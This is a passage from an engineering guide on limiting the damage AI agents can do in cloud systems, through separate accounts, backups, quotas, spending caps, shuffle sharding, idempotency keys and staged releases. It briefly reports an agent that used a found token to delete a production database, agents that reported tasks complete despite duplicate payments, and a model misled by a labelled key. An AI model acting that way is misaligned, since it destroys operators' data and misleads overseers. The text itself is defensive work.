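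AWS does not charge for additional accounts, and its basic service for managing them is free, though some of the automation around it costs extra. The larger burden is labour, because a company may have hundreds of accounts, each needing the right users, settings and monitoring. AWS considers automation essential at that scale. Developers also lose easy access to production data, which can make some faults harder to reproduce.

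Backups under another identity would have limited the loss even after the agent found the token. The production system could send copies to a different account that lets it add files but not delete them, as the bucket's owner did with Carlos. The second account should also keep earlier versions, so that a damaged copy cannot replace a good one. With hourly copies, deleting the database would destroy at most about an hour of records, whereas PocketOS initially lost three months of them.

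The company pays for the extra storage and for testing that it can restore the data. It also has another copy of confidential records to protect. AWS recommends a dedicated account for managing backups across an organisation. This is convenient, but an agent with administrative access to that account might be able to delete every system's backups at once.

Backups can pass a restore test and still be within the agent's reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends putting the recovery path outside the part of the system that can fail. It warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while depending on credentials whose compromise would also destroy it. A better test would revoke every credential on the agent's machine, then try to restore the data.

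A third option is to use separate identities for reading and writing. An agent can investigate a credential mismatch with read access alone, then propose a repair for a person or a deployment program to carry out. This prevents the agent from deleting anything, but work stops at each repair, with the same risk of careless approval as Claude Code's permission prompts. The agent can still leak whatever it reads. A compromise is to let the agent write but not delete, which allows it to do most of its work. On AWS, a service control policy could reserve deleting production volumes for one role that no agent can use.

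A company that could adopt only one of these designs should probably choose the separate backups. The other two require the company to anticipate which credentials the agent will find, whereas a backup that the production identity cannot delete survives even if the company guesses wrong. Such a backup would not have prevented PocketOS's outage, but rental businesses would have recovered their recent bookings as soon as PocketOS restored it.

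### When an outside service offers only broad permissions

PocketOS could not have created a token limited to domains if Railway did not offer one. The provider of an outside service decides how finely customers can divide their permissions, but an operator can still choose which account a token comes from.

Railway's broadest token covers every workspace the account belongs to. A company could open a second Railway account for its agent and invite that account only to a staging workspace. Even the second account's broadest token would then have no access to production. This imitates AWS's separation of accounts without requiring new features from Railway. The company may have to pay for another user, and it must make sure nobody later invites the agent's account to the production workspace for convenience.

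Some services also assign roles to members. On Railway, an administrator can restrict an environment so that other members can release code to it but cannot see its logs or its variables, the settings in which developers often store credentials. An agent with its own ordinary membership would have less access than one using the founder's login, though it could still release faulty code.

The operator can also keep copies of its data with another provider. In the Railway forum thread, one customer reported adding another backup tool after reading Crane's post. How much that helps depends on where the tool stores its copies, because the token that deleted PocketOS's volume could have deleted anything else in the same Railway account. Crane used payment records and emails to reconstruct bookings. These survived because other companies held them, and the Railway token did not work there, but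 they were an incomplete and laborious substitute for a backup.

Copies help only with what someone can restore. If the outside service sends payments or messages, a second account for the agent can still keep it away from most of the company's money or contacts. Within that account, the agent can do whatever its token allows, and only the service can impose a tighter limit.

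## How service quotas limit volume and speed

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but usually not how many times. An agent that can issue one refund can often issue a thousand. Providers limit volume with service quotas, which cap how many resources an account may hold or how many requests it may make. If an operator knows the most damage one action can do, it can use the quota to calculate the most damage an agent can do before someone stops it. This is useful for small, repeated actions such as refunds, but not when one action can destroy everything. Providers' default quotas are also often too high to protect a customer from its own agent.

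### Amounts, rates and simultaneous work

Google Cloud divides quotas into three kinds. An allocation quota caps how much of a resource a customer can hold at once, such as the number of virtual machines. A rate quota caps use over a period, for example 1,000 requests a day. A concurrent quota caps how many operations can run at the same time. It usually applies to slow operations, such as creating a virtual machine, which can take up to an hour.

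Suppose a faulty agent responds to every error by starting another server. An allocation quota of 100 stops it at 100 servers, which also limits the hourly bill. A rate quota only slows it down, and a concurrent quota lets it start more servers as earlier requests finish. An allocation quota doesn't prevent deletions, and each deleted server frees space under the quota, so an agent could create and delete servers indefinitely.

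Providers set quotas partly for fairness. An Amazon engineer, writing for AWS, compares them to a restaurant's limit on how long each party could keep a table on holidays. When a single customer overloads a service, AWS would rather restrict that customer than reject requests indiscriminately. AWS's *REL 1* (2020) adds that quotas protect services from abuse and stop customers from accidentally acquiring more resources than they need.

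A quota that gives each customer a fair share of a huge service can still allow far more damage than one company could withstand. AWS's *How do I increase and manage API Gateway throttling quotas?* gives a default of 10,000 requests per second for API Gateway, which receives requests for customers' software. An agent could do a great deal of damage without approaching that limit.

Customers can also have many quotas raised. AWS's *Request a Quota Increase with Service Quotas* explains that some quotas are adjustable and others are fixed, and that each applies to one Region unless AWS states otherwise. AWS may approve a request in full, in part or not at all, and it says an increase can take a couple of days. At Google, automated systems evaluate most requests, and customers can turn on a tool that requests more quota whenever their usage approaches the limit.

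That tool suits a growing business, but it could raise the limit just as an agent is running out of control. On AWS, an agent with the right permission could request a higher quota itself because, according to *What is Service Quotas?*, customers can request increases through a programming interface. An operator that relies on a quota for containment should withhold that permission and leave automatic increases off.

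### The token bucket

Most rate limits at AWS use an algorithm called the token bucket. The tokens are permits to make requests, not the access tokens that agents use as credentials. The bucket starts with a fixed number of permits, and each request removes one. New permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, AWS refuses the request.

AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives an example from EC2, which rents out virtual servers. One type of request for information has a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 20 per second. A customer can make 100 requests at once and then continue at 20 per second. If the customer pauses instead, the bucket refills in five seconds.

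If the bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens per second, the number of operations N that can pass in t seconds is limited by

N ≤ B + r·t.

B is the maximum number of tokens in the bucket at the start, and r·t is the number that can arrive later. A bucket of 100 that refills at 10 per second lets through at most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 operations in 60 seconds.

This bound requires the provider to enforce the limit even when it has spare capacity. Loyola University Chicago's *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* contrasts the token bucket with fair queuing, which gives an idle sender's share to the others. A token bucket leaves that share unused, so each sender has a fixed maximum. However, AWS sometimes relaxes its limits to use spare capacity, and it suggests letting tenants' agents exceed their normal limits during quiet periods. This makes better use of the servers, but it could loosen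 the limits at night, when fewer people are watching the agents.

### From a rate to a bound on harm

If no single operation can do more than h dollars of harm, the total harm H before someone stops the agent is limited by

H ≤ h·(B + r·t).

Here t is the time from the first harmful operation until the agent can no longer act. It includes the time people need to notice the problem, find the right credential and revoke it. If each of the 700 operations is a refund of at most $50, the company can lose up to $35,000 in the first minute.

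Of that sum, $5,000 comes from the initial burst, which may be over before anyone can react. The remaining $30,000 accumulates at $500 per second. If the company can tolerate a loss of only $10,000, or 200 refunds, it has ten seconds to stop the agent. A company that needs ten minutes must set tighter limits. It could keep the bucket at 100 and add one token every six seconds, which allows 200 refunds in ten minutes. Or it could shrink the bucket to 20, which cuts the immediate loss to $1,000 and allows a refill rate of 18 tokens per minute for the same total. The smaller bucket would delay legitimate work more often when many customers ask for refunds at once.

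The value of h must be the worst case given what the agent has already done. Deleting one of two copies of a file may do no harm, but then deleting the other destroys the file. Huang and Zhou warn about actions that are individually safe but dangerous in combination. An operator that measures each action separately would set h too low for such actions.

For some actions, EC2's published limits apply to the number of servers affected as well as the number of requests. Launching 1,000 servers with one request therefore uses as much of the server allowance as launching them one at a time.

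| Action | Bucket | Refill per second | Most in one minute | Most in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to delete a disk backup | 100 | 5 | 400 | 18,100 |
| Servers permanently shut down | 1,000 | 20 | 2,200 | 73,000 |
| Servers launched | 1,000 | 2 | 1,120 | 8,200 |

A separate quota on the number of servers may stop launches sooner. But if a company had 90 disk backups, an agent with permission to delete them could delete them all in the first burst. These limits protect EC2 from overload, and they would do little to protect a customer from its own agent unless the customer was very large.

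An operator can often set tighter limits on requests that pass through its own systems. AWS recommends separate limits on each tenant's requests, simultaneous calls to AI models, and use of shared memory and tools. A limit on incoming requests alone would be weaker, because one request to an agent may lead to hundreds of tool calls.

### Operations with unequal consequences

The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with a single call, so even a limit of one operation would not have prevented the deletion. In such a case h is the value of the whole database, and multiplying it by a number of operations is not useful to the operator. The operator has to reduce h first, by withholding the permission or keeping a backup that the agent cannot delete.

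For actions that vary less drastically, an operator can require more tokens for the more consequential ones. Airbnb does something similar to protect its database, where requests that look alike can create very different amounts of work. It assigns each request a number of "request units" and subtracts them from the caller's bucket.

A company could meter its refund agent by the dollar in the same way, with each dollar refunded using one unit. With a bucket of 5,000 units and a refill rate of 500 per minute, the agent could refund at most $10,000 in ten minutes, whether it issued 200 small refunds or a few large ones. The limiter would have to refuse any refund larger than the remaining balance. If it checked only that the bucket was not empty, a $50,000 refund could pass with one unit left.

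This works for refunds because the request includes the amount. A request to delete a file doesn't include the file's value, so the company would have to estimate it, and the limit would be only as reliable as the estimates. Limiting requests by how much server work they take, as Airbnb does, wouldn't help either, because deleting a valuable file may take very little work.

### One counter for many agents

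If each of n agents has its own bucket, the group can perform n·(B + r·t) operations. Twenty refund agents with the limits in the first example could issue 14,000 refunds in a minute and lose $700,000. An agent that can create more agents, or new identities for itself, can increase n.

EC2 avoids this problem within an account. AWS attributes every user's requests to the account, so twenty agents in one account share the same allowance. But each Region has its own allowance, so an agent that can work in ten Regions has ten allowances. An operator can reduce the total by blocking unused Regions.

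Each account has its own quotas, so putting agents in separate accounts limits what each can reach but increases the number of requests they can make in total. Google has the same problem with projects, its containers for resources, because most of its quotas apply per project. Some quotas instead apply to a folder or a whole organisation, and all the projects inside share them. Google also limits how many projects a user or a program's identity can create, which makes it harder to get more quota by opening new ones.

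Agents can still exceed a shared quota if several check it at once. Stigg's *Multi-Tenant vs. Single-Tenant for Engineers* gives the example of a customer with 100 credits left. Two services check the balance before either subtracts anything, so each spends all 100, and the customer ends up 100 credits over the limit. If twenty agents did the same, the overrun could reach 1,900 credits. Checking and subtracting in one indivisible step prevents this, because the next agent then reads the new balance.

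One way to do this is to have a central service control the counter. In one such service, documented on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software for the Go programming language, a program requests a token before it calls another system. The service either grants the token immediately or returns a wait time. This restrains an agent only if the agent cannot call the other system without requesting a token. A gateway should therefore obtain the token, since the agent's traffic already has to pass through it.

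When agents and engineers share a quota, one agent can use up what everyone else needs. If a runaway agent exhausts an account's quota for launching servers, engineers in that account cannot launch replacements. An operator can reduce this risk by giving each agent a small quota of its own and also counting every action against a larger shared one. An agent that delegates work should give its helpers part of its own quota, not a new one.

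The operator must also decide whether agents should stop when the quota counter is unavailable. Stopping them can turn the counter's failure into an outage, but letting them continue removes the limit. For irreversible actions such as payments, stopping is safer.

### Totals that keep growing

A rate limit does not cap the total number of actions an agent can take, because that total can keep growing for as long as the agent runs. A limit of one refund per minute allows up to 43,200 refunds over 30 days, or $2.16 million at $50 each. A slow agent may also attract less attention than one that issues hundreds of refunds in a minute.

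A program may retry a request after it is refused. AWS builds automatic retries into its software libraries and recommends progressively longer waits between attempts. Retries help legitimate programs recover from a temporary limit, but they may also let an agent finish a mistaken mass deletion later.

Daily limits have a similar weakness. Google resets its daily quotas at midnight Pacific Time. An agent with a quota of 1,000 requests per day could use all of it just before midnight and again just after, making 2,000 requests in a few minutes without exceeding either day's limit.

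To bound the total, the operator needs an allowance that does not refill. Setting r to zero reduces the formula to H ≤ h·B, however long the agent runs. A company might allow 20 refunds for a task and require a person to approve any more. Legitimate work would also have to wait for approval at the twenty-first refund, so the company has to balance interruptions against the loss it can accept. It should also store the count outside the agent's session. Otherwise, an agent that kept crashing and restarting could regain its full allowance each time, leaving the total unbounded.

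### Spending caps and billing delay

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend on a service. Many cloud budgets only send alerts, so the agent keeps running until someone reads the alert and acts. heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs* notes that traditional cost-management tools report spending and issue warnings without intervening.

In March 2026, Google began letting developers set monthly dollar limits for each project on its Gemini API. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports that the limits came seven months after a billing error left some developers with bills of more than $70,000. Those developers had never used the services they were billed for, so the bills are not an example of runaway agent spending.

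Google Cloud has since introduced a broader preview of spending caps. G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026), a test by a Japanese Google Cloud reseller, found in late July that the caps stopped a service when it reached its limit. They covered only four services: the Gemini API, Google's platform for agents, and two services that run customers' code. All other Google Cloud services still offered only alerts. If an agent rents ordinary virtual machines there, a quota on the number of machines is a firmer limit than a budget.

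A spend cap applies to one service in one project. When spending exceeds the budget, Google Cloud halts usage but does not delete the customer's resources. G-gen and IT Brief UK say the block remains until someone lifts it, but Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says the service resumes automatically at the start of the next budget period, usually the first of the month. An operator should assume the service will resume, and disable a faulty agent before then.

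The block also comes late, because Google must measure and price usage before comparing the cost with the cap. IT Brief UK reports that Google aims to act within minutes for AI services, while some other cloud charges take hours to reconcile. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user said the delay for the Gemini API was about ten minutes and feared that a programming error could cost thousands of dollars in that time.

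The operator can estimate the overrun by multiplying the highest possible spending rate by the delay before spending is blocked. If an agent can spend $30 per minute and the delay is ten minutes, a $500 cap allows about $800 of spending. A rate quota reduces the overrun by limiting how fast the agent can spend. Some charges continue regardless of the cap, including fixed fees for capacity the customer has already committed to buy.

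Prepaid credit can avoid the overrun if the provider rejects requests as soon as the balance reaches zero. The forum user says OpenAI and Anthropic offer this kind of billing. Prepaid credit limits spending only if the operator has not set up automatic top-ups.

The evidence on other hard caps is thinner. Torii, a software vendor, reports on its blog that OpenAI removed its hard caps on API spending earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. It also says AWS can cap an individual run on Bedrock, its AI model service. Operators should confirm that these caps are available for their own accounts.

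Torii points out that each provider can cap only the usage it can see. An agent with a $500 limit at Google and a $500 limit at Anthropic can spend $1,000 in total, plus any overrun. To enforce one combined limit, the operator would need its own counter in front of both providers.

Even an exact spending cap limits only what the provider charges. Deleting a database may cost nothing and can reduce the next bill, so an agent could destroy a company's records without spending any of its budget.

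## How shuffle sharding separates customers on shared servers

Quotas limit how much of a service one customer can use, but they do not help when a single request crashes whichever server receives it. Cells confine that request to one cell, but every customer in that cell still loses service. Shuffle sharding reduces the number of customers who lose service together by giving each one a shuffle shard, a small set of servers picked from a larger pool. Two customers rarely have the same set. An operator of AI agents can use the technique for its own pools of interchangeable machines, but not for a bank account or a code repository, because the agent has no equivalent one to switch to.

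### The Route 53 problem

Amazon developed shuffle sharding for Route 53, its DNS service. DNS translates names such as amazon.com into the numerical addresses computers use. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains that attackers flood DNS servers with fake requests, sometimes to extort money from a business. Thousands of these attacks happen every day. If all domains shared the same servers, an attack on one could take the rest offline.

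Buying enough spare capacity to absorb any attack would have meant paying thousands of dollars for each extra server, while attackers with hijacked computers could add fake clients for pennies. Buying enough specialised machines to filter out attack traffic for every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the service by months. The team wanted to spend money only on defending domains that were under attack.

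### The mathematics with eight servers

Suppose a service has eight servers and assigns each customer two, in case one fails. If the servers are grouped into four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash both its servers also cuts off service to everyone else on that pair, or about a quarter of all customers.

With shuffle sharding, engineers pick two servers at random for each customer. Eight servers form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2, because the order does not matter). If one customer crashes servers 1 and 4, the effect on any other customer depends on whether it uses one, both or neither of them.

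| Failed servers shared | Pairs | Probability | Effect on the other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1/28 (3.6%) | No service |
| One | 12 | 12/28 (43%) | Service continues if requests can go to the other server |
| None | 15 | 15/28 (54%) | No direct effect |

If customers' programs retry failed requests on their other server, 1 in 28 customers loses service, a seventh as many as with fixed pairs. Without retries, the 12 in 28 customers who share one server also lose about half their requests. The average loss is then 1/28 + ½ × 12/28 = 1/4, the same as with fixed pairs. Shuffling alone spreads the same total loss across more customers, and adding retries reduces it.

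Random pairs also need less spare capacity. When one server in a fixed pair fails, its partner has to do twice as much work. With random pairs, the failed server's customers have second servers spread across the other seven, so each does only a seventh more work if traffic is even.

Engineers can also give each customer more servers, such as four out of eight. That allows 70 combinations, so only 1 in 70 customers shares all four servers with the customer causing the problem. However, 69 in 70 share at least one, so nearly everyone depends on retries. An earlier account, AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 combinations for two servers and 1,680 for four because it counts different orderings of the same servers separately.

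### From eight servers to 2,048

If a pool has n servers and each customer gets k of them, the number of combinations is "n choose k":

C(n, k) = n! / (k! · (n − k)!).

The probability that two customers share exactly i servers is

C(k, i) · C(n − k, k − i) / C(n, k).

Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and gives each domain four. That would allow about 730 billion combinations if any four could be used together, but according to AWS's *A Case Study in Global Fault Isolation*, each domain gets one name server from each of four groups. If the groups are equal in size, there are 512⁴, or about 69 billion, possible combinations.

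AWS also never lets a domain share more than two name servers with any earlier domain. This rule is much stricter, because no two domains can then have the same servers from the first three groups. If the groups are equal in size, the rule allows at most 512³ domains, or about 134 million. But it guarantees that an attack that overwhelms all four of one domain's name servers leaves every other domain with at least two.

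During an attack, AWS can identify the targeted domain and move it to capacity reserved for attacks. AWS says other customers notice nothing, but it gives no measurements from real attacks to support this.

Route 53 had the advantage that its clients already retried unanswered lookups. Most people's computers look up names through a resolver, a program usually run by their internet provider or employer. If one name server does not answer, the resolver can try another. Repeating a lookup changes nothing, so these retries are safe.

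### Cortex and Grafana Labs

Engineers outside Amazon have also adopted the technique. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* describes how Cortex, an open-source database for monitoring data, uses it. Assigning each tenant four of 50 servers allows about 230,000 combinations. Two random tenants have a 71% chance of sharing no server, a 26% chance of sharing one, a 2.7% chance of sharing two and a 0.0004% chance of sharing all four.

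Grafana Labs' *How shuffle sharding in Cortex leads to better scalability and more isolation* (2021) adds a simulation to these calculations. Cortex writes each piece of data to three servers and needs confirmation from two, so without shuffle sharding, any two servers failing together could cause an outage for every tenant. Grafana Labs, which runs Cortex commercially, simulated 60 to 70 servers and 1,000 tenants of realistic sizes. With the shard sizes it chose, a two-server failure affected about 2% of tenants, and the load on each server varied by roughly 20%. Giving tenants fewer servers reduced this to less than 1% of tenants, but the busiest server then had about twice the load of the least busy.

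### What the technique assumes

Shuffle sharding works when any server can serve any customer, problems caused by a customer affect only the servers handling that customer's requests, clients can retry safely, and the servers do not all have the same fault.

Servers are less interchangeable when they store data. Cortex keeps recent measurements on particular servers, so if an operator assigns fewer servers to a tenant, later queries may miss data on the servers no longer assigned. Operators have to switch off part of the shuffle sharding for several hours to make this change safely.

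Automatic repairs can spread crashes beyond the customer's own servers. If a Cortex tenant repeatedly sends a poison pill and Cortex immediately replaces each crashed server with a healthy one, the tenant can eventually crash every server in the pool. Operators can delay the replacement, with a suggested delay of one minute. This slows the spread but leaves the tenant with fewer working servers in the meantime.

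The calculations also assume one troublemaker at a time. In the eight-server example, two troublemakers with no server in common take out four servers, which leaves six of the 28 pairs, or 21%, with no working server. Three such troublemakers leave 54% of pairs with no working server, and four take down the whole service.

Retries also need spare capacity, because they add work just when some servers are down. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. With five layers and three tries at each, one request can become 243 requests to the database at the bottom. AWS therefore prefers to retry at a single layer.

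Shuffle sharding doesn't help if every server in the pool has the same broken software. Engineers can limit the damage from other shared faults by choosing servers in different places. If four of the eight servers are in one Availability Zone and four are in another, AWS's software can pick two from each. This leaves 36 of the 70 possible four-server combinations, but no customer loses all four servers when one zone fails.

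### Pools that an agent's operator runs

An operator may run several pools of this kind: workers (programs that carry out agents' tasks), machines that run the model, and servers that provide tools. AWS's Lambda service already uses shuffle sharding for a similar pool. Aleksandrov and Pandey's *Handling billions of invocations* describes how Lambda assigns each customer to several random queues and puts each new job in the shortest one. If each customer gets two of 100 queues, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so two customers have a 0.02% chance of sharing both. Aleksandrov and Pandey call the technique remarkably effective but give no before-and-after figures.

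An operator could assign workers to its customers in the same way. If one customer's documents made every worker that opened them run out of memory, most other customers would still have a working one. The operator should assign workers by customer, not by session, because a customer with many sessions could otherwise affect most of the pool.

Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* shows how quickly shuffle sharding's protection can weaken as the number of heavy sources of requests grows. Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, uses shuffle sharding to assign requests to queues. If each source is assigned eight of 64 queues, the chance that one heavy source covers all of a light source's queues is about one in four billion, but the chance that sixteen heavy sources together cover them is 36%.

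Shuffle sharding is best suited to the machines that run the model. The model only returns text, so retrying a request on another machine changes nothing elsewhere, although the retry costs more and may give a different answer. Shuffle sharding helps when a request overloads a machine, but not when a request misleads the model, because every machine running that model is likely to make a similar mistake.

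Retrying a whole task on another worker is riskier. If the first worker sent an email and then crashed, the second may send it again unless the operator keeps a record of completed steps outside the workers. This can also happen without a crash, since Lambda sometimes runs the same job more than once, according to AWS's *Why are the asynchronous event sources taking a long time to trigger*. Tool servers have the same problem with actions such as payments, though repeating a search is harmless.

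### Unique objects outside the pool

A company's bank account and main code repository are each one of a kind. If an agent empties the account, another customer's account cannot replace it. In the formula, n is 1, so only one combination is possible.

The company could open eight accounts and let each agent use two. The balances in those two accounts would limit what the agent could spend, so fixed pairs would work as well as shuffled ones. Money lost from one account could not be recovered from another. Extra copies of a repository help agents that only read it, but developers still need to agree on which copy receives changes.

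The bank or code host may run many interchangeable servers. These keep the service available if some fail, but they all act on the same account or repository. A valid request to delete a repository has the same result whichever server receives it.

### When a retry repeats the effect

Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay an invoice and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, or the bank may have paid and only its reply was lost. If the agent retries through another server, the bank may pay twice. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that it is fairly easy to perform an action at most once, by never retrying, or at least once, by retrying until confirmation arrives, but harder to perform it exactly once.

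The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client sends with the original request and every retry. Amazon Pay stores its response to the first request with a given key and returns the same response to later requests with that key. If the client changes the request's details but keeps the key, Amazon Pay returns an error.

Without a key, the agent can check whether the payment exists before it retries. But if the original request is still on its way, the agent finds no payment and sends another, and both go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot prevent the duplicate payment unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

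Li also tested nine models on six simulated services. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the most capable models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56% of runs. Automatic retries by the software around the model reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so its operator might not know to look for the duplicate.

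When Li changed the services to accept a key for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key created a duplicate. The services and faults were artificial, so the rates may differ in practice, but the advantage of keys follows from how they work.

Models do not always use the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and sometimes also showed it an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time. An operator can avoid the problem by having the program around the model attach the key.

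That program must use the same key when a retry moves to another worker. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent's ID, the action, its contents and the time period. If the second worker has a different agent ID, or the retry falls in the next time period, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate. A safer method is to create the key once, before the first attempt, and store it where every worker can read it.

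None of this helps if the outside service does not accept keys. AWS's sample code for one such case, a payment charge, turns retries off. This prevents a retry from charging the customer twice, but if the request is lost, the invoice stays unpaid until someone notices.

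## Shared control systems and gradual release of changes

Cells and shuffle shards contain a fault only if it strikes one part of a service at a time. However, the parts usually share something, such as a quota system or the process that distributes new settings. A fault that strikes several supposedly separate parts because of what they share is called a common-cause fault. Such faults caused large outages in 2025 at Google Cloud, AWS and Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for other companies' websites. The usual remedy is to release each change to a small part of the system first. Operators can do the same when they give AI agents a new model or new instructions, though in some cases only if a supplier lets them choose when to switch.

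### The cost of sharing

Suppose a service has N equal cells. A share s of incidents strikes something common to all of them and affects every customer. Each of the other incidents strikes one cell and affects 1/N of customers. The expected share of customers that an incident affects is then

s + (1 − s)/N.

| Cells | Expected share affected if s = 5% | Expected share affected if s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
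| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.1% |

If s is 5%, no number of cells can bring the average below 5%. With more than 19 cells, shared faults account for more than half of the average. Starting from 100 cells, doubling the number would reduce the average only to about 5.5%, whereas halving s would reduce it to about 3.5%.

The values of s here are illustrative. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because a shared fault may slow a service or break some of its functions without stopping it for everyone.

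### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's report on its outage of 12 June 2025, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, traces the outage to Service Control, which checks incoming requests against policies and quotas. Each Region had its own copy of Service Control and its own policy database. On 29 May engineers added a quota check, releasing it Region by Region. The new code would crash if a policy contained certain blank fields, but no policy triggered that code during the release, so it caused no crashes then.

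Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google manages quotas globally, so it copies quota policies around the world within seconds. Service Control read the new policy in every Region and crashed repeatedly.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a "red button" to switch off the new check and had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller Regions recovered first. In one large Region, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took about two hours and 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) gives Google's preliminary figure of three hours for the whole incident. The status record in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists seven hours and 27 minutes, probably because some products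 took longer to recover.

Google's public status page depended on the failed systems, so the company did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to spread global data gradually, leaving time to detect errors. It also said it would put changes to critical programs behind feature flags, switches that engineers can turn on one Region at a time. It planned to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through if a check breaks. Failing open makes sense when the alternative is an outage for every customer, but it makes less sense for a quota that restrains an agent.

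### AWS, October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes a failure in the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list which load balancers should receive requests and spread them over many servers. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in three Availability Zones and put the plans into effect.

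On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow to apply an old plan. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting obsolete ones. The slow Enactor had checked that its plan was current only once, before the delay, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's main address in the Region no longer pointed to any servers. None of the Enactors could repair the record. Running them in separate zones protected them from a local power cut, but all three could change the same record.

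Engineers restored the record by 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the failure began, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. EC2 uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers, and it lost track of many of them during the failure. So many needed checking at once that the checks timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. New virtual servers then started without working network connections. Automatic health checks treated some healthy load balancers as faulty and took them out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity.

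The Region's boundary contained most of the damage. One exception was Redshift, AWS's data analysis service. For about an hour and a half, its customers in every Region could not run queries using one common type of login, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This would limit the damage even when the automation removes capacity by mistake, just as a quota can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes.

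### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detector uses a file of "features", the traits of a request that help a machine-learning model judge whether a person or a program sent it. A database query regenerates the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes it across its network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November its engineers changed some database permissions, partly to stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The change made the query return duplicate entries, which took the file from about 60 features to more than the traffic software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed when it read the file.

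Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Database servers with the change produced bad files and the others produced good ones, so the network kept failing and recovering. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. The gradual release did not contain the damage because each file still went to the entire network at once.

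Traffic began failing at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers largely restored it at 14:30 by distributing an earlier version of the file, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Cloudflare's later plan, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the main disruption at about two hours and ten minutes.

The same plan describes a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had instantly distributed another settings change, this time to protect customers from a newly found security flaw. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, but not settings changes.

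### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, engineers install a change in one cell, wait, measure how the cell performs, and extend the change to more cells if nothing has gone wrong. If the measurements worsen, software automatically restores the previous version. AWS's *Cell deployment* recommends releasing changes this way, in waves of one or more cells. Staged release reduces s in the formula because a faulty change caught in the first cell affects only that cell's customers instead of every customer. If staged release caught four out of five such faults, s would fall from 5% to 1%, and the average incident in a service with 100 cells would affect about 2% of customers instead of 6%.

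The waiting time depends on how rare the fault is. If a change breaks a fraction p of requests, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

assuming the failures are independent. A fault in one request per thousand has about a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 requests. Google's faulty code would have passed however long engineers waited, because p was zero until the bad policy arrived. Engineers must therefore also stage the data that activates new code, or deliberately exercise the code during the release.

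Cloudflare calls its version of this process health-mediated deployment. Each team defines which measurements count as success or failure, the release schedule and the response to failure. New software goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to free customers and then to increasing shares of everyone else. As part of its "Code Orange: Fail Small" programme, completed in spring 2026, Cloudflare built Snapstone, a tool that releases settings the same way. Snapstone packages each change, monitors the results as it spreads and reverses it if necessary. Most internal settings changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

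Cloudflare also changed its bot detector so that, if a file it cannot read gets through, it should reject the file and keep using the last good one. If no good file is available, traffic should pass without the detector. Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. That prediction is plausible for a fault that causes immediate crashes, but a change that slowly corrupts data could spread much further before anyone noticed.

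Releasing changes in stages delays urgent ones as well as faulty ones. A company that takes a day to release a security fix leaves some customers exposed for that day. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network instantly, though it still lets customers' own settings spread within seconds.

Engineers also need access to the tools that reverse a change. During Cloudflare's outages, its own security systems kept some staff from using those tools. The company has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 people.

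### Static stability

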